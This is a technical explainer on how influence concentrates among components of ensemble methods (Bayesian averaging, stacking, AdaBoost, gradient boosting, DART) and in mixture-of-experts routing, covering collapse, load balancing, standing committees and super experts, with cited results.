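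Minka adds that even if two hypotheses have error rates of 20% and 19.99%, the second will eventually get all the weight. Long before that, chance would usually give nearly all the weight to one of them. If the two err independently and each treats an error as having probability 0.2, one will usually have 99% of the weight within a few hundred examples, but the more accurate one wouldn't reliably be ahead until there were tens of millions of examples.

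He proposes keeping Bayes' rule but making each hypothesis a weighted combination of the original models. The posterior still concentrates, but on one set of weights. In the example with models that forecast 50% and 80%, it would settle on weights of two thirds and one third, which give the correct forecast of 60%.

Stacking looks for the best combination directly. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, fit each model to all the data except one observation and record the probability it gives to that observation. After repeating this for every observation, they choose the weights that maximise

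sum over observations of ln(weighted average of the models' probabilities)

where the weights can't be negative and must sum to one. Bayes' rule scores each model alone and then averages. Stacking scores the average itself, so a model can earn weight by correcting another's errors even if it predicts worse on its own.

For the fair coin, with models that set the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6, stacking gives each model close to half the weight. After 10,000 flips, the stacking weights typically differ from one half by about 0.025, whereas the Bayesian posterior has usually put nearly all its weight on one model.

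Yao and colleagues tested Bayesian averaging and stacking on data from a bell curve centred on 3.4, with eight candidate curves of the same width centred on 1, 2 and so on up to 8. Bayesian averaging converged on the curve centred on 3. Stacking kept a combination of curves and forecast better except in very small samples, although no combination of the candidates matches the true curve exactly.

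Under Bayesian averaging with equal priors, adding a second copy of the curve centred on 4 doubles that curve's combined weight relative to the others. With 15 observations, the forecasts got worse as more copies were added. Stacking was unaffected. Anyone who can add components to a Bayesian average can therefore increase a prediction's influence by entering it several times, unless the priors compensate.

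Stacking weights are unstable in small samples, and Yao and colleagues found that their approximation for leaving out observations was poor when there were fewer than five observations per parameter. In the example with models that give probabilities of 50% and 80%, the weight on the second model would typically be off by 0.16 after 100 flips. Stacking can also let one model dominate. If the models gave probabilities of 70% and 80% for the same coin, no combination could do better than the first model alone, and stacking would give it nearly all the weight once there was enough data.

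### Learning from an untrustworthy expert

Misspecification can also arise when the learner trusts a source too much. Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, study a learner that repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. It has a list of possible worlds, each with its own rewards, and a prior over them. In each round it draws a world from its posterior and takes the action that would be best there. It can also observe an expert's outcomes, but not the expert's actions.

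A naive learner assumes that the expert always takes the best action, so it gives more weight to worlds in which the best action would produce outcomes like the expert's. This can help greatly if the assumption is right. In one set of experiments, the true world had an action whose outcome was certain, and the learner chose perfectly after observing the expert five times.

If the expert isn't reliable, the posterior concentrates on the world whose best action would produce outcomes closest to those observed, as in Berk's analysis. An expert who occasionally errs may only slow the learner down, but an adversarial one can mix genuine outcomes with others chosen to suggest a false world, the one whose best action does worst in reality. Once the share of misleading outcomes is large enough, the mix resembles the false world more than the true one. More data then make the learner more certain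 of the wrong answer, and its losses relative to the best action grow in proportion to time. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call such a learner "confidently wrong". In their simulations, the learner did worse with a mostly adversarial expert than with no expert data.

The remedy is to stop assuming that the expert is competent. The learner keeps a joint posterior over worlds and over how often the expert takes each action. In every round it estimates whether the expert's outcome or its own would be more informative about the best action, and learns only from that one. In the test, the expert took the best action half the time and otherwise acted at random. When expert data were potentially very informative, the naive learner had high, persistent losses, while the learner that modelled the expert switched to its own experience.

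This defence assumes that the expert can choose its actions but can't fabricate their outcomes, and that it acts according to the same fixed probabilities throughout. An expert that takes the best actions until the learner trusts it and then changes its behaviour violates the second assumption. Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe experts whose behaviour changes over time as the most critical subject for future work, although they have in mind an expert that is still learning.

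## Boosting: when one weak learner outweighs the rest

Boosting also takes a weighted vote, but it builds its own components one at a time, training each to correct the mistakes of those before it. Researchers call the components weak learners because each has to be only slightly better than guessing. *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) gives the example of a spam filter rule that labels any email containing "buy now" as spam. The rule misses most spam but still does better than guessing.

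### AdaBoost step by step

Freund and Schapire introduced AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, in the same paper as Hedge. It starts with a set of labelled examples, all with equal weight, and repeats three steps:

1. Fit a weak learner to the weighted examples. Its error is the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
2. Give the learner a vote of ½ ln((1 − error)/error).
3. Multiply the weight of each example it got wrong by e^vote and the weight of each example it got right by e^(−vote), then rescale so that the weights sum to one.

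The finished ensemble picks the class with the larger total vote. A learner's weight, in the sense used so far, is its vote divided by the sum of all the votes. The third step applies the multiplicative update to examples instead of components, and it raises the weight of the examples the learner misclassifies.

Suppose the first learner misclassifies one of ten emails. Its error is 10% and its vote is 1.10. After reweighting, that one email has half of the total weight and the other nine share the rest. Whatever a learner's error, the examples it got wrong always end up with half the weight, so it does no better than a coin flip under the new weights. The next learner therefore needs a different rule to beat chance.

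The second learner gets the difficult email right but three others wrong. Its error on the new weights is 16.7%, which gives it a vote of 0.80. So far the first learner has control, because its vote of 1.10 decides every email on which the two disagree. If the third learner errs only on three of the six emails that both earlier learners got right, its error is 10% and its vote is also 1.10. Any two learners can then outvote the third, and at least two are right about every email, so the ensemble classifies all ten correctly.

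The third learner has as large a vote as the first, although it gets three of the original emails wrong and the first gets only one wrong. This can happen because AdaBoost tests each learner on a different weighting of the examples. A large vote means that the learner did well when the weighting emphasized examples that earlier learners got wrong. Under multiplicative weights, all the experts are judged on the same outcomes, so their weights are a direct comparison of their records.

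### What a low error buys

| Error | Vote | Learners with 40% error needed to outvote it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.20 | 2 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 3 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 6 |
| 1% | 2.30 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 3.45 | 18 |
| 0 | unbounded | no number is enough |

If the first learner has an error of 1% and every later one has an error of 40%, the ensemble's output matches the first learner's for the first twelve rounds. After that, the others can overrule it only when nearly all of them agree. The first learner's control therefore depends partly on when training stops.

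AdaBoost doesn't need a strong learner to work. Schapire shows that if every learner's error is at most ½ − γ, the ensemble gets at most a fraction e^(−2γ²*T*) of the training examples wrong after *T* rounds. With errors of 40%, γ is 0.1, and 346 rounds are enough to classify 1,000 training examples perfectly. If the errors are all exactly 40%, each learner has 1/346 of the total vote.

The vote grows slowly as the error falls, by about 1.15 for each tenfold reduction, until the error reaches zero and the formula gives an infinite vote. A decision tree can easily reach zero training error if it is large enough to give every training example its own leaf, however badly it predicts new cases. The procedure that Winston and Ortiz set out for students in *Boosting notes* stops training once the ensemble classifies every sample correctly, so a perfect first learner would be the whole ensemble.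 An operator can avoid the infinite vote by treating any error below, say, 5% as 5%. No vote could then exceed 1.47, and eight learners with 40% error could together overrule any other learner.

### The first tree in gradient boosting

Gradient boosting, now the more common form, adds up the numerical predictions of its components, usually small decision trees, instead of counting votes. With squared-error loss, each new tree predicts the residuals, the differences between the true values and the ensemble's current predictions. With other losses, it predicts the direction each prediction should move to reduce the loss.

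*DART* (Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach, 2015) describes a problem called over-specialization, in which the first tree makes most of the prediction and later trees noticeably change the output for only a few cases. The ensemble is then very sensitive to the first tree's choices, and the later trees may fit quirks of individual examples. In the paper's test on CT scans, the 100th tree's average contribution was about 15 orders of magnitude smaller than the first tree's.

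That figure exaggerates the imbalance because it averages each tree's predictions over the training data and then takes the absolute value. With squared error, the first tree's predictions already have the right average, so each later tree's positive and negative predictions cancel to zero, apart from rounding. Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach also averaged the absolute values of the predictions, and the first tree's contribution was still orders of magnitude larger than the others'.

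The usual remedy is shrinkage, which multiplies each new tree by a factor ν between 0 and 1 before adding it. Practitioners often call ν the learning rate, but it scales a tree's output, whereas η scales the effect of losses on weights. With ν = 0.1, the first tree supplies a tenth of the overall average, the second a tenth of what remains, and so on. The 100th tree's average is then 0.9⁹⁹ times the first's, or about 1/34,000, which agrees with the four orders of magnitude that Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach measured. The first 22 trees together supply 90% of the average, so shrinkage replaces one dominant tree with a dominant group.

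Small values of the learning rate ν remain standard. The *DART* page in the documentation for XGBoost, a widely used boosting library, says the library mostly combines a huge number of trees with a small learning rate, and that trees added late are unimportant. *Reconstruction of the Equations of State (EoSs) of Compact Stars* (2025), which applies boosting in astrophysics, calls the improvement from shrinkage impressive.

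### Dropping trees during training

Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach's method, DART, temporarily removes a random set of existing trees before fitting each new one. The new tree has to make up for the missing trees as well as correct the ensemble's errors, so it learns something about most cases. DART then puts the *k* removed trees back, multiplying each of them by *k*/(*k* + 1) and the new tree by 1/(*k* + 1). For example, if two removed trees each contributed 3 to a prediction, the new tree learns to contribute about 6. After rescaling, all three contribute about 2, so the total stays about the same. Removing no trees gives ordinary gradient boosting, and removing all of them every time gives a random forest, in which the trees are trained independently.

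They compared the three methods on public datasets, tuning the shrinkage factor for ordinary boosting.

| Task | Measure | DART | Gradient boosting | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating CT slices along the body | Error (lower is better) | 27.98 | 29.28 | 32.33 |
| Ranking web pages | Ranking score for the top three results (higher is better) | 46.70 | 46.31 | – |
| Detecting faces | Accuracy (higher is better) | 97.14% | 97.07% | 96.30% |

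DART had the lowest error on the CT task at every ensemble size from 25 to 1,000 trees. In face detection, the best DART ensemble beat the best ordinary one, but ordinary boosting was more accurate at three of the five sizes. The random forest did worst overall even though none of its trees depends on an earlier one, so spreading influence more evenly seems to help only up to a point. XGBoost offers dropout as an optional mode.

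Fang, Tan and Hooker (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression*, build on an earlier method that averages the trees, so that each of 1,000 trees has a share of one thousandth. But if each tree fits whatever the current average leaves unexplained, the average settles at half the true signal, where it equals the remainder. Dropout reduces this loss by ignoring some existing trees when fitting each new one, which leaves more of the signal to fit. If training keeps each existing tree with probability 0.4, the average settles at 1/(1 + 0.4), or 71% of the signal, and Fang and colleagues rescale the final prediction to recover the rest. Their proofs assume that the shape of each tree doesn't depend on the labels it is fitting. Ordinary boosting doesn't meet this assumption, but their experiments worked well without it.

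### How a few wrong labels change the votes

AdaBoost gives more weight to difficult examples, which becomes a weakness when some labels are wrong. A mislabelled example looks like a very difficult one, and its weight keeps growing as long as the ensemble's learners predict its true class instead of the given label.

AdaBoost's steps gradually minimise the sum, over all examples, of e^(−score), where an example's score is the total vote for its label minus the total vote against it. Related algorithms use other convex functions that fall towards zero as the score rises. In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2009) prove that for any such function, and any rate of random label errors above zero and below one half, there is a dataset that is easy to learn without the errors but on which the booster does no better than a coin flip with them.

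Their dataset has only four examples, two of them identical, and two weak learners that output a number instead of a plain yes or no. The correct label is always positive. One version looks like this:

| Example | Copies | Output of learner 1 | Output of learner 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Puller | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Penalizer | 2 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Learner 1 is right about all four examples, so a classifier that used only learner 1, with any positive vote, would be perfect. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, minimising AdaBoost's sum gives learner 1 a vote of about 1.1 and learner 2 a vote of about 10.4. Learner 2 then has 90% of the total vote, and the ensemble gets both penalizers wrong.

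This happens because learner 1 is very confident about the large-margin example, so the mislabelled copies of that example would add enormously to the booster's sum if learner 1's vote were large. With a vote of only 1.1, learner 1 has almost no effect on the other three examples, where its output is 0.01. The booster can reduce the sum further by raising learner 2's vote, which lowers the puller's contribution more than it raises those of the two penalizers. The wrong labels therefore hold down the better learner's vote, and the worse learner controls the predictions on the examples where the two disagree.

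Long and Servedio prove that neither stopping early nor limiting the total vote in advance prevents the failure. They also ran a larger version with 21 yes-or-no features as the weak learners and 10% of labels flipped. An equal vote among the features would have been wrong only on the flipped labels, but AdaBoost's training error averaged 33% after 100 rounds. Two variants designed to be less sensitive to noise, LogitBoost and MadaBoost, averaged 30% and 27%. Yoav Freund's *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) finds that, on the same problem, LogitBoost gives relatively large weights to the mislabelled large-margin examples and pullers, and a small weight to each penalizer.

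Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that many later researchers were wrong to blame convex functions or boosting itself for the failure on Long and Servedio's data. Their own algorithm minimises the same kind of function. It fails on this data when it builds a single weighted vote, but makes the best possible predictions at any noise level when it builds a decision tree. In a weighted vote, a learner has the same weight on every input, so reducing that weight because of one example weakens the learner everywhere. A tree can give a learner influence in only one region. Their analysis assumes that training covers every possible input, so it does not show how well these trees would predict new cases.

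### Limiting the effect of bad labels

Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, keep the weighted vote but cap the combined total between −½ and ½ for every input. They also add a penalty proportional to the sum of the votes' sizes. No example can then have a large negative score, so a mislabelled one can't dominate training. Across their eight main datasets, flipping 10% of labels raised AdaBoost's average error from 18.3% to 22.3%, while their method's rose from 17.9% to 19.7%. On the German dataset, AdaBoost had the lower error with clean labels (24% against 27%), but with noise its error rose to 30% while theirs stayed at 27%.

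However, the cap applies to the total, not to any learner's share of it. The cap would be satisfied if one learner had a vote of ½ and no other learner had a vote. It prevents a learner with zero error from getting an infinite vote, but that learner could still determine every output.

Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ITBoost*, try to identify the bad labels instead. They record whether the ensemble's prediction for each example is too high or too low in each round. If an example's errors change direction erratically, they reduce its weight by up to 63%. On one dataset, their method stayed accurate at noise levels that badly affected standard boosting, but they ran all the methods on default settings and didn't test other boosters designed for noise. They also exclude systematic and adversarial label errors, because these produce the same steady patterns as genuinely difficult examples.

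### Votes that don't change in use

A component with aims of its own has fewer ways to gain influence in boosting than under multiplicative weights. AdaBoost sets the weight of each learner's vote once, during training, and the finished ensemble uses the same weights for every new input. A learner can't gain influence by being accurate after training, so it has no reason to build up a good record then and exploit it later. Most weak learners are also tiny rules or trees, chosen in training for their low error, and they can't plan.

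Fixed votes also mean that if a boosted learner starts failing in use, it keeps its full vote until someone retrains the ensemble. The failing leader in the multiplicative weights example, by contrast, lost its majority after about 114 bad rounds. If a boosted learner did well on the training examples but badly on a kind of input they didn't include, nothing in AdaBoost would correct it.

An attacker would more plausibly corrupt the training data. Mazuelas and Álvarez tested such an attack by flipping the labels of the examples with the largest margins, the most damaging ones to corrupt. On a credit dataset, AdaBoost's error rose much faster under this attack than under random flips, while their own method got only mildly worse.

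Regular retraining would bring back some of the strategic problem. Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach suggest that when the target drifts, an operator could periodically drop some trees and train replacements on new data. If the operator kept the trees that had recently performed best, a tree's accuracy in use would again affect its future influence, and each retraining would act as one round.

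## Mixture-of-experts routing: how collapse starts and why it lasts

In a mixture-of-experts network, the components are neural networks, and a small network called the router sets their weights. The router computes new weights for each input, so an expert can dominate one output and contribute nothing to the next. Each expert learns only from the inputs it receives, so its weight also affects how good it becomes. In multiplicative weights, Bayesian mixtures and boosting, a component's weight has no effect on its skill.

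*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces the design to 1991, when every expert contributed to every output. Language models now use the design to save computation. Kimi K2, for example, selects 8 of 384 experts for each token (a word or part of a word), so each token uses only about 3% of the model's trillion parameters.

### How the router assigns weights

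A token reaches the router as a list of numbers. The router multiplies them by a learned matrix to give each expert a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares:

share of expert *i* = e^(score of *i*/*T*) ÷ (sum of e^(score/*T*) over all experts)

The temperature *T* sets how strongly the shares respond to differences in score. With *T* = 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. Halving *T* raises the first expert's share to 87%.

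Top-*k* selection then keeps only the *k* experts with the highest scores. *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE* (Su and Liu, 2026) analyses a version in which the router rescales the remaining shares so that they sum to one. With *k* = 2 and *T* = 1, the first two experts in the example would get 73% and 27%. The output is the average of the selected experts' outputs, weighted by these shares.

As with multiplicative weights, the log-odds between two experts equal the gap between their scores divided by *T*. But a router calculates each score from the current input, and the score is not a running total of past losses or any other running measure of accuracy. The router's parameters are learned by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the whole network's loss.

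On each training input, gradient descent raises the scores of experts whose outputs would have improved the combined output if given more weight. An expert can therefore gain weight by correcting the others' errors, as in stacking, even if it would do badly alone. The router's parameters stop changing when training ends, so how well an expert performs in use doesn't affect its influence. The regret guarantee for multiplicative weights doesn't cover such a system during training or afterwards.

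### The feedback loop

Top-*k* selection makes training uneven. As Li explains, an expert outside the top *k* for a token gets no gradient from that token. A selected expert learns from the token and improves on similar ones, so the next gradient steps are more likely to raise its score, which brings it more tokens.

In routing collapse, a few experts handle most tokens and the rest stop learning. Much of the network's capacity then goes unused. The network also runs more slowly, because large models spread their experts over many processors, and the processors that hold the popular experts become bottlenecks.

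An early lead doesn't always end in collapse, because training usually includes something that pulls large scores back down. The result depends on whether that pull is stronger than the push that raises them.

### A two-expert model

Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, analyzes that contest for two experts. At each step, the router picks one expert at random, with probabilities equal to their softmax shares. The chosen expert's score rises by a small step size times *a*, the strength of reinforcement. Each score also shrinks by the same step size times γ (gamma), the rate of forgetting, times its current value.

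In this model, which has no measure of accuracy, an expert's score rises whenever it is chosen, and *a* stands for everything that makes a chosen expert more likely to be chosen again, including its extra training.

If the steps are small, the random choices average out. The gap between the two scores, *y*, then changes at the rate

rate of change of *y* = *a* × (share of expert 1 − share of expert 2) − γ*y*

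= *a* × tanh(*y*/2*T*) − γ*y*

The function tanh is almost equal to its argument when the argument is small, and it levels off at 1 when the argument is large. For a small gap, then,

rate of change of *y* ≈ (*a*/2*T* − γ) × *y*

If the bracket is negative, any small gap shrinks and the router returns to an even split, but if it is positive, the gap grows. Balance is therefore stable only while *a* is below 2γ*T*, so stronger forgetting or a higher temperature makes collapse less likely.

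Take γ = 0.1 and *T* = 1, which puts the threshold at 0.2. With *a* = 0.15, a small gap halves about every 28 units of time. With *a* = 0.3, it doubles about every 14 units, or every 1,400 updates if the step size is 0.01. The growth slows as tanh levels off, and it stops when reinforcement and forgetting cancel:

0.3 × tanh(*y*/2) = 0.1 × *y*

The solution is *y* ≈ 2.58, so the router settles where the leading expert has a share of 1/(1 + e^(−2.58)), or about 93%. The two experts are identical in this model, so chance alone determines which one leads.

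Forgetting also limits how far ahead the leader can get. The difference in shares can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed *a*/γ, which is 3 here, however long training lasts. Multiplicative weights have no forgetting term, so under them the leader's log-odds would keep growing with its record.

Kiselev finds that an even split among *N* experts withstands small disturbances as long as *a* is below *N*γ*T*. A larger pool tolerates more reinforcement because each expert at first receives only 1/*N* of it. The calculation doesn't show which experts would dominate once the even split breaks down.

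### Why removing the cause isn't enough

Something outside the loop can favour one expert, such as training data that suit it better. Kiselev models this as a constant skew, *h*, in the rate of change of *y*, where a positive skew favours expert 1. The table shows what happens to one router as the skew changes slowly, with the same values as before and *a* = 0.3.

| Stage | Skew | Share of expert 1 |
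|---|---|---|
| 1. The data favour expert 1 | 0.05 | 96% |
| 2. The skew disappears | 0 | 93% |
| 3. The data mildly favour expert 2 | −0.03 | 88% |
| 4. The data favour expert 2 more | −0.05 | 4% |
| 5. The skew disappears again | 0 | 7% |

Removing the skew that caused the collapse lowers expert 1's share by only three percentage points, because its high share now produces enough reinforcement to maintain itself. Ending this state takes an opposing skew greater than 0.042. As the opposing skew approaches that limit, expert 1's share falls to about 79%, then drops to 4% without settling at an even split.

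With no skew, expert 1 can thus have 93% or 7%, depending on what happened earlier. Physicists call such dependence on history hysteresis. Kiselev gives the limit as a formula:

largest skew the leader can withstand = 2γ*T* × (sinh *q* × cosh *q* − *q*), where cosh² *q* = *a*/(2γ*T*)

The limit is zero at the threshold and rises with *a*, so a more strongly reinforced collapse is harder to reverse.

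The persistence applies only to changes in the skew. If the skew is zero and *a* falls below 0.2, the even split becomes the only stable state, and the router gradually returns to it. A penalty on unequal loads can have the same effect. Kiselev subtracts ρ (rho) times the amount by which each expert's load exceeds one half, which replaces *a* with *a* − ρ. In the example, a ρ of 0.1 or more would end the collapse.

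Kiselev also trained small networks with two experts, sending each input to only one of them. In one test, on recognising handwritten digits, the router had a built-in bias towards one expert. Without a balancing penalty, a larger bias made the loads less equal and the answers less accurate. With the penalty, the loads stayed closer to even and accuracy didn't fall in the same way. The experts were deliberately too small to do the job alone. If they had been larger, a collapse would hardly have affected accuracy. In these networks an expert could also lose every input, a state that is practically irreversible and that the smooth equation doesn't capture.

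### Why a suppressed expert recovers slowly

Kiselev's forgetting rule acts directly on the scores. A real router has to learn from gradients, and Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, show that these become very weak for an expert with a small share. Under gradient descent,

rate of change of an expert's score = its share × its advantage

where the advantage is how much more the loss would fall from giving weight to this expert than from giving it to the experts in proportion to their current shares. An expert with a share of 0.1% therefore gets a very weak signal even if it would be much better than the leader. Turning the score back into a share adds a second slowdown, because a given rise in score adds little to a share that is close to zero.

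For two experts, if *p* is the share of the suppressed one and *D* is the benefit of moving weight to it from the other, the two effects combine into

rate of change of *p* = 2*p*²(1 − *p*)² × *D*

Under multiplicative weights, a small weight doesn't weaken the signal, so *p* changes at the rate *p*(1 − *p*) × *D*, with only one factor of *p*. The table compares how long an expert takes to return to a share of one half under the two rules when *D* = 1.

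| Starting share | Time under multiplicative weights | Time under gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 5,009 |

Each tenfold reduction in the starting share adds 2.3 units of time in the first case and multiplies the time by about ten in the second.

With more than two experts, recovery can be faster. Xu and colleagues write the growth rate of a small share as the share itself times a coefficient Γ (capital gamma), which depends on how the other experts are doing. If the starting share is ε (epsilon), the recovery time grows in proportion to

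- ln(1/ε), if Γ stays roughly constant however small the share is
- 1/ε^α, if Γ shrinks in proportion to the share raised to a positive power α

The two-expert case has α = 1. The logarithmic case can arise when the experts with the largest shares also raise the loss the most. Gradient descent then lowers their scores, so the suppressed expert gains share even though its own score barely changes. If the leading experts do no worse than the minor ones, the suppressed expert no longer gains share this way.

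Training the experts doesn't guarantee recovery either. Xu and colleagues study a simplified network in which all experts share one target and can learn to produce any output. They prove that no expert's share goes to zero in the long run, as long as the experts keep learning. This is because once the combined output matches the target, the error and its gradient vanish, and the shares stop changing. An expert can therefore stay suppressed because the others have learned to match the target without it.

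Xu and colleagues then tested recovery in Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each network had six layers with eight experts per layer and selected two experts per token. They trained the networks on news articles without load balancing. In one test, they held an expert's share down and then released it. Within 1,024 training steps, 24 of 32 experts regained an average share of 5%. When each expert could accept only a limited number of tokens, 29 of 32 did. None recovered while the suppression continued.

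Their main experiment altered the training signal. They chose a regularly used expert, reduced its average share to between 0.5% and 4%, and made two copies of the network. One copy trained normally. In the other, they removed the difference between the router gradients for this expert and its main competitor, but only on the class of articles that had used the expert most. Removing it added 44 steps to an average recovery time of 796, counting runs that didn't recover as 1,024 steps. When capacity was limited, it added 59 steps to an average of about 811.

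So the gradient on those articles helped the expert recover, but recovery took only 6% to 7% longer without it. The experiment doesn't test the recovery-time law, which Xu and colleagues checked only on equations they had constructed to meet its conditions. The law also assumes plain gradient descent, but the Transformers were trained with AdamW, a common method that divides each parameter's updates by the recent size of its gradients. This scaling may offset part of the slowdown.

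### Two ways to balance the load

Since recovery can be slow, developers usually try to prevent collapse from the start. The standard tool is a load-balancing loss, which they multiply by a small coefficient and add to the main loss. Su and Liu define it as

balancing loss = *N* × sum over experts of (*f* × *P*)

where *N* is the number of experts, *f* is the fraction of tokens that select an expert and *P* is the expert's average softmax share before selection. Suppose there are four experts, the router selects one per token, and *f* and *P* are equal. An even split then gives a balancing loss of 1, a split of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% gives 2.08, and a complete collapse gives 4. In this case the loss is simply *N* divided by the effective number of experts. Training can't adjust *f* directly because it is a count, so it lowers the loss by reducing *P* for the experts with the highest counts.

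The balancing loss can steer a token away from its best expert when that expert is already busy. Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, warn that the balancing gradients can conflict with those of the main task, which may slow training or limit the model's final quality. Strong balancing can also suppress specialisation.

The balancing loss can also prevent a collapse more easily than it can reverse one, because its gradient passes through the same softmax and shrinks when the collapse is severe. Suppose two experts have shares *p* and 1 − *p* on every token, and their loads match those shares. The size of the gradient for each score is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in load. That product is 0.072 at a split of 90 to 10, but only 0.0097 at 99 to 1.

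Loss-Free Balancing, a newer method described in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026), removes the extra loss. Each expert has a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score before choosing the top *k*. After each training batch, the method raises the bias by a fixed amount *u* if the expert received fewer tokens than average and lowers it by *u* if it received more.

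The bias doesn't depend on gradients, so an expert's tiny share doesn't slow its adjustment. With *u* = 0.001, an underused expert gains 0.002 per batch on an overused one and can close a score gap of 2 after 1,000 batches. But the method adjusts every expert's bias by the same amount, however far the expert's load is from the average, and it may send a token to an expert that the learned scores alone would not have selected.

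Teng and colleagues compared the two methods and their own, DRMoET, on models of two sizes. The table shows average scores on seven language tests, using the best setting they report for each method.

| Training method | 746 million parameters | 10.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing loss | 54.0 | 66.3 |
| Bias method | 50.8 | 64.3 |
| DRMoET | 55.2 | 67.7 |

The bias method did worse than the balancing loss at both sizes. However, the comparison comes from researchers proposing a rival method, and for the larger model they report only one value of *u*, which they tuned separately.

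### What balanced totals can hide

A router can balance the load across experts while letting a single expert almost completely determine the layer's output on each token. For example, if it gives expert A 99% of the weight on half of the tokens and expert B 99% on the other half, each expert has half the total load and the balancing loss is at its minimum.

Su and Liu express this as an identity. If the concentration of a set of shares is its Kullback-Leibler divergence from equal shares, then

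average concentration on single tokens = concentration of the average shares + dependence of the shares on the token

In the example, the average concentration is 0.64 nats, out of a possible 0.69. All of it comes from the last term, which the balancing loss doesn't penalise. Developers want some of this concentration, because an expert can't specialise if every token gets the same mixture. But you can't tell from the average load which expert has the most weight on a particular output.

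Balanced loads also don't guarantee that every expert performs well. Teng and colleagues point out that lower-ranked experts receive weaker training signals, so the model does badly when an imperfect router selects one of them. DRMoET keeps the balancing loss but weights the training loss more heavily for experts with high losses, much as AdaBoost emphasises difficult examples. When Teng and colleagues forced tokens to go to middle-ranked experts, the rise in loss was 4.3% smaller with DRMoET than with standard training.

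Some systems put one group of experts on each processor and select a fixed number of experts from every group, which keeps the processors equally busy. But Molodtsov and colleagues note that the groups then train on similar tokens and may learn the same things. Their method penalises concentration among the selected experts but rewards routing that strongly favours a few experts for each token. In a model with seven billion parameters, it improved balance by 40% over a comparable open model, OLMoE-7B. It also reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 5.6%.

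### Standing committees

Trained language models still route tokens unevenly. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for experts that a model favours whatever the subject. They gave three open models the questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains. In each layer, they recorded the routing shares at the last token of the question and found the experts that ranked in the top *k* in more than 80% of the domains. Of these, they kept the ones with the best combinations of high average rank and low variation across domains. They call these experts a standing committee.

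The committees had between one and five members.

| Model | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Largest committee share | Layers where the committee had over half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 44.0% | 0 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 70.5% | 10 of 26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 67.0% | 5 of 48 |

These are large shares for so few experts. But in Wang and colleagues' results, the committees hold a majority of the routing weight in only 15 of 90 layers, although the paper describes them as holding it consistently.

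The committees are also less permanent than the name suggests. The last token of an exam question may be similar in every subject, which would make routing look more uniform than it is across the whole text. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web pages in ten languages and again found small committees with large shares, but the committee was the same as on the exam in only one of the 14 layers they list. When they reduced the number of experts OLMoE selects per token from eight to six, only 39% of the original members remained.

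To test whether the committees matter, they set the members' routing weights to zero in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and rescaled the rest.

| Layer | Committee members | Committee's share | Correct answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None masked | – | – | 39% | 3% |
| 2 | 3 | 52.0% | 12% | 36% |
| 10 | 1 | 23.6% | 9% | 36% |
| 26 | 2 | 34.6% | 3% | 38% |

Masking a single expert in layer 10 cut correct answers from 39% to 9%. Removing the committee with the largest routing share did the least harm. In all three cases, most of the lost correct answers became missing answers, while wrong answers stayed between 52% and 59%. The model left more than a third of the questions unanswered, up from 3%, which suggests that masking did more than remove particular knowledge.

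Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't mask other experts with similar shares for comparison, so the test can't show that committee membership made these experts important. They also suggest that load-balancing losses may work against a natural tendency to centralise. They studied only finished models, so they didn't test whether training without such a loss would give better results.

### Super experts

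An expert's effect on the output depends on what it produces as well as its weight. An expert with 5% of the weight and an output a hundred times larger than the others' will dominate the weighted sum. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a few such experts in every model it examined. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three most extreme experts produce maximum values of 744, 540 and 430, while the next highest expert reaches 63.5.

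They tested how important these super experts are by skipping them whenever the router selected them. For comparison, they skipped the same number of randomly chosen experts.

| Model | Experts skipped | Normal average score | Without super experts | Without random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 |
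| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning mode | 3 of 6,144 | 69.4 | 4.0 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

The last two rows use harder tests of mathematics, science and programming. Without its three super experts, Qwen3 in reasoning mode scored zero on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, down from 80%. On another mathematics test, it repeated itself in nearly every answer until it reached the length limit. Skipping random experts from the same layers did almost no harm, so the super experts' layers don't explain the result.

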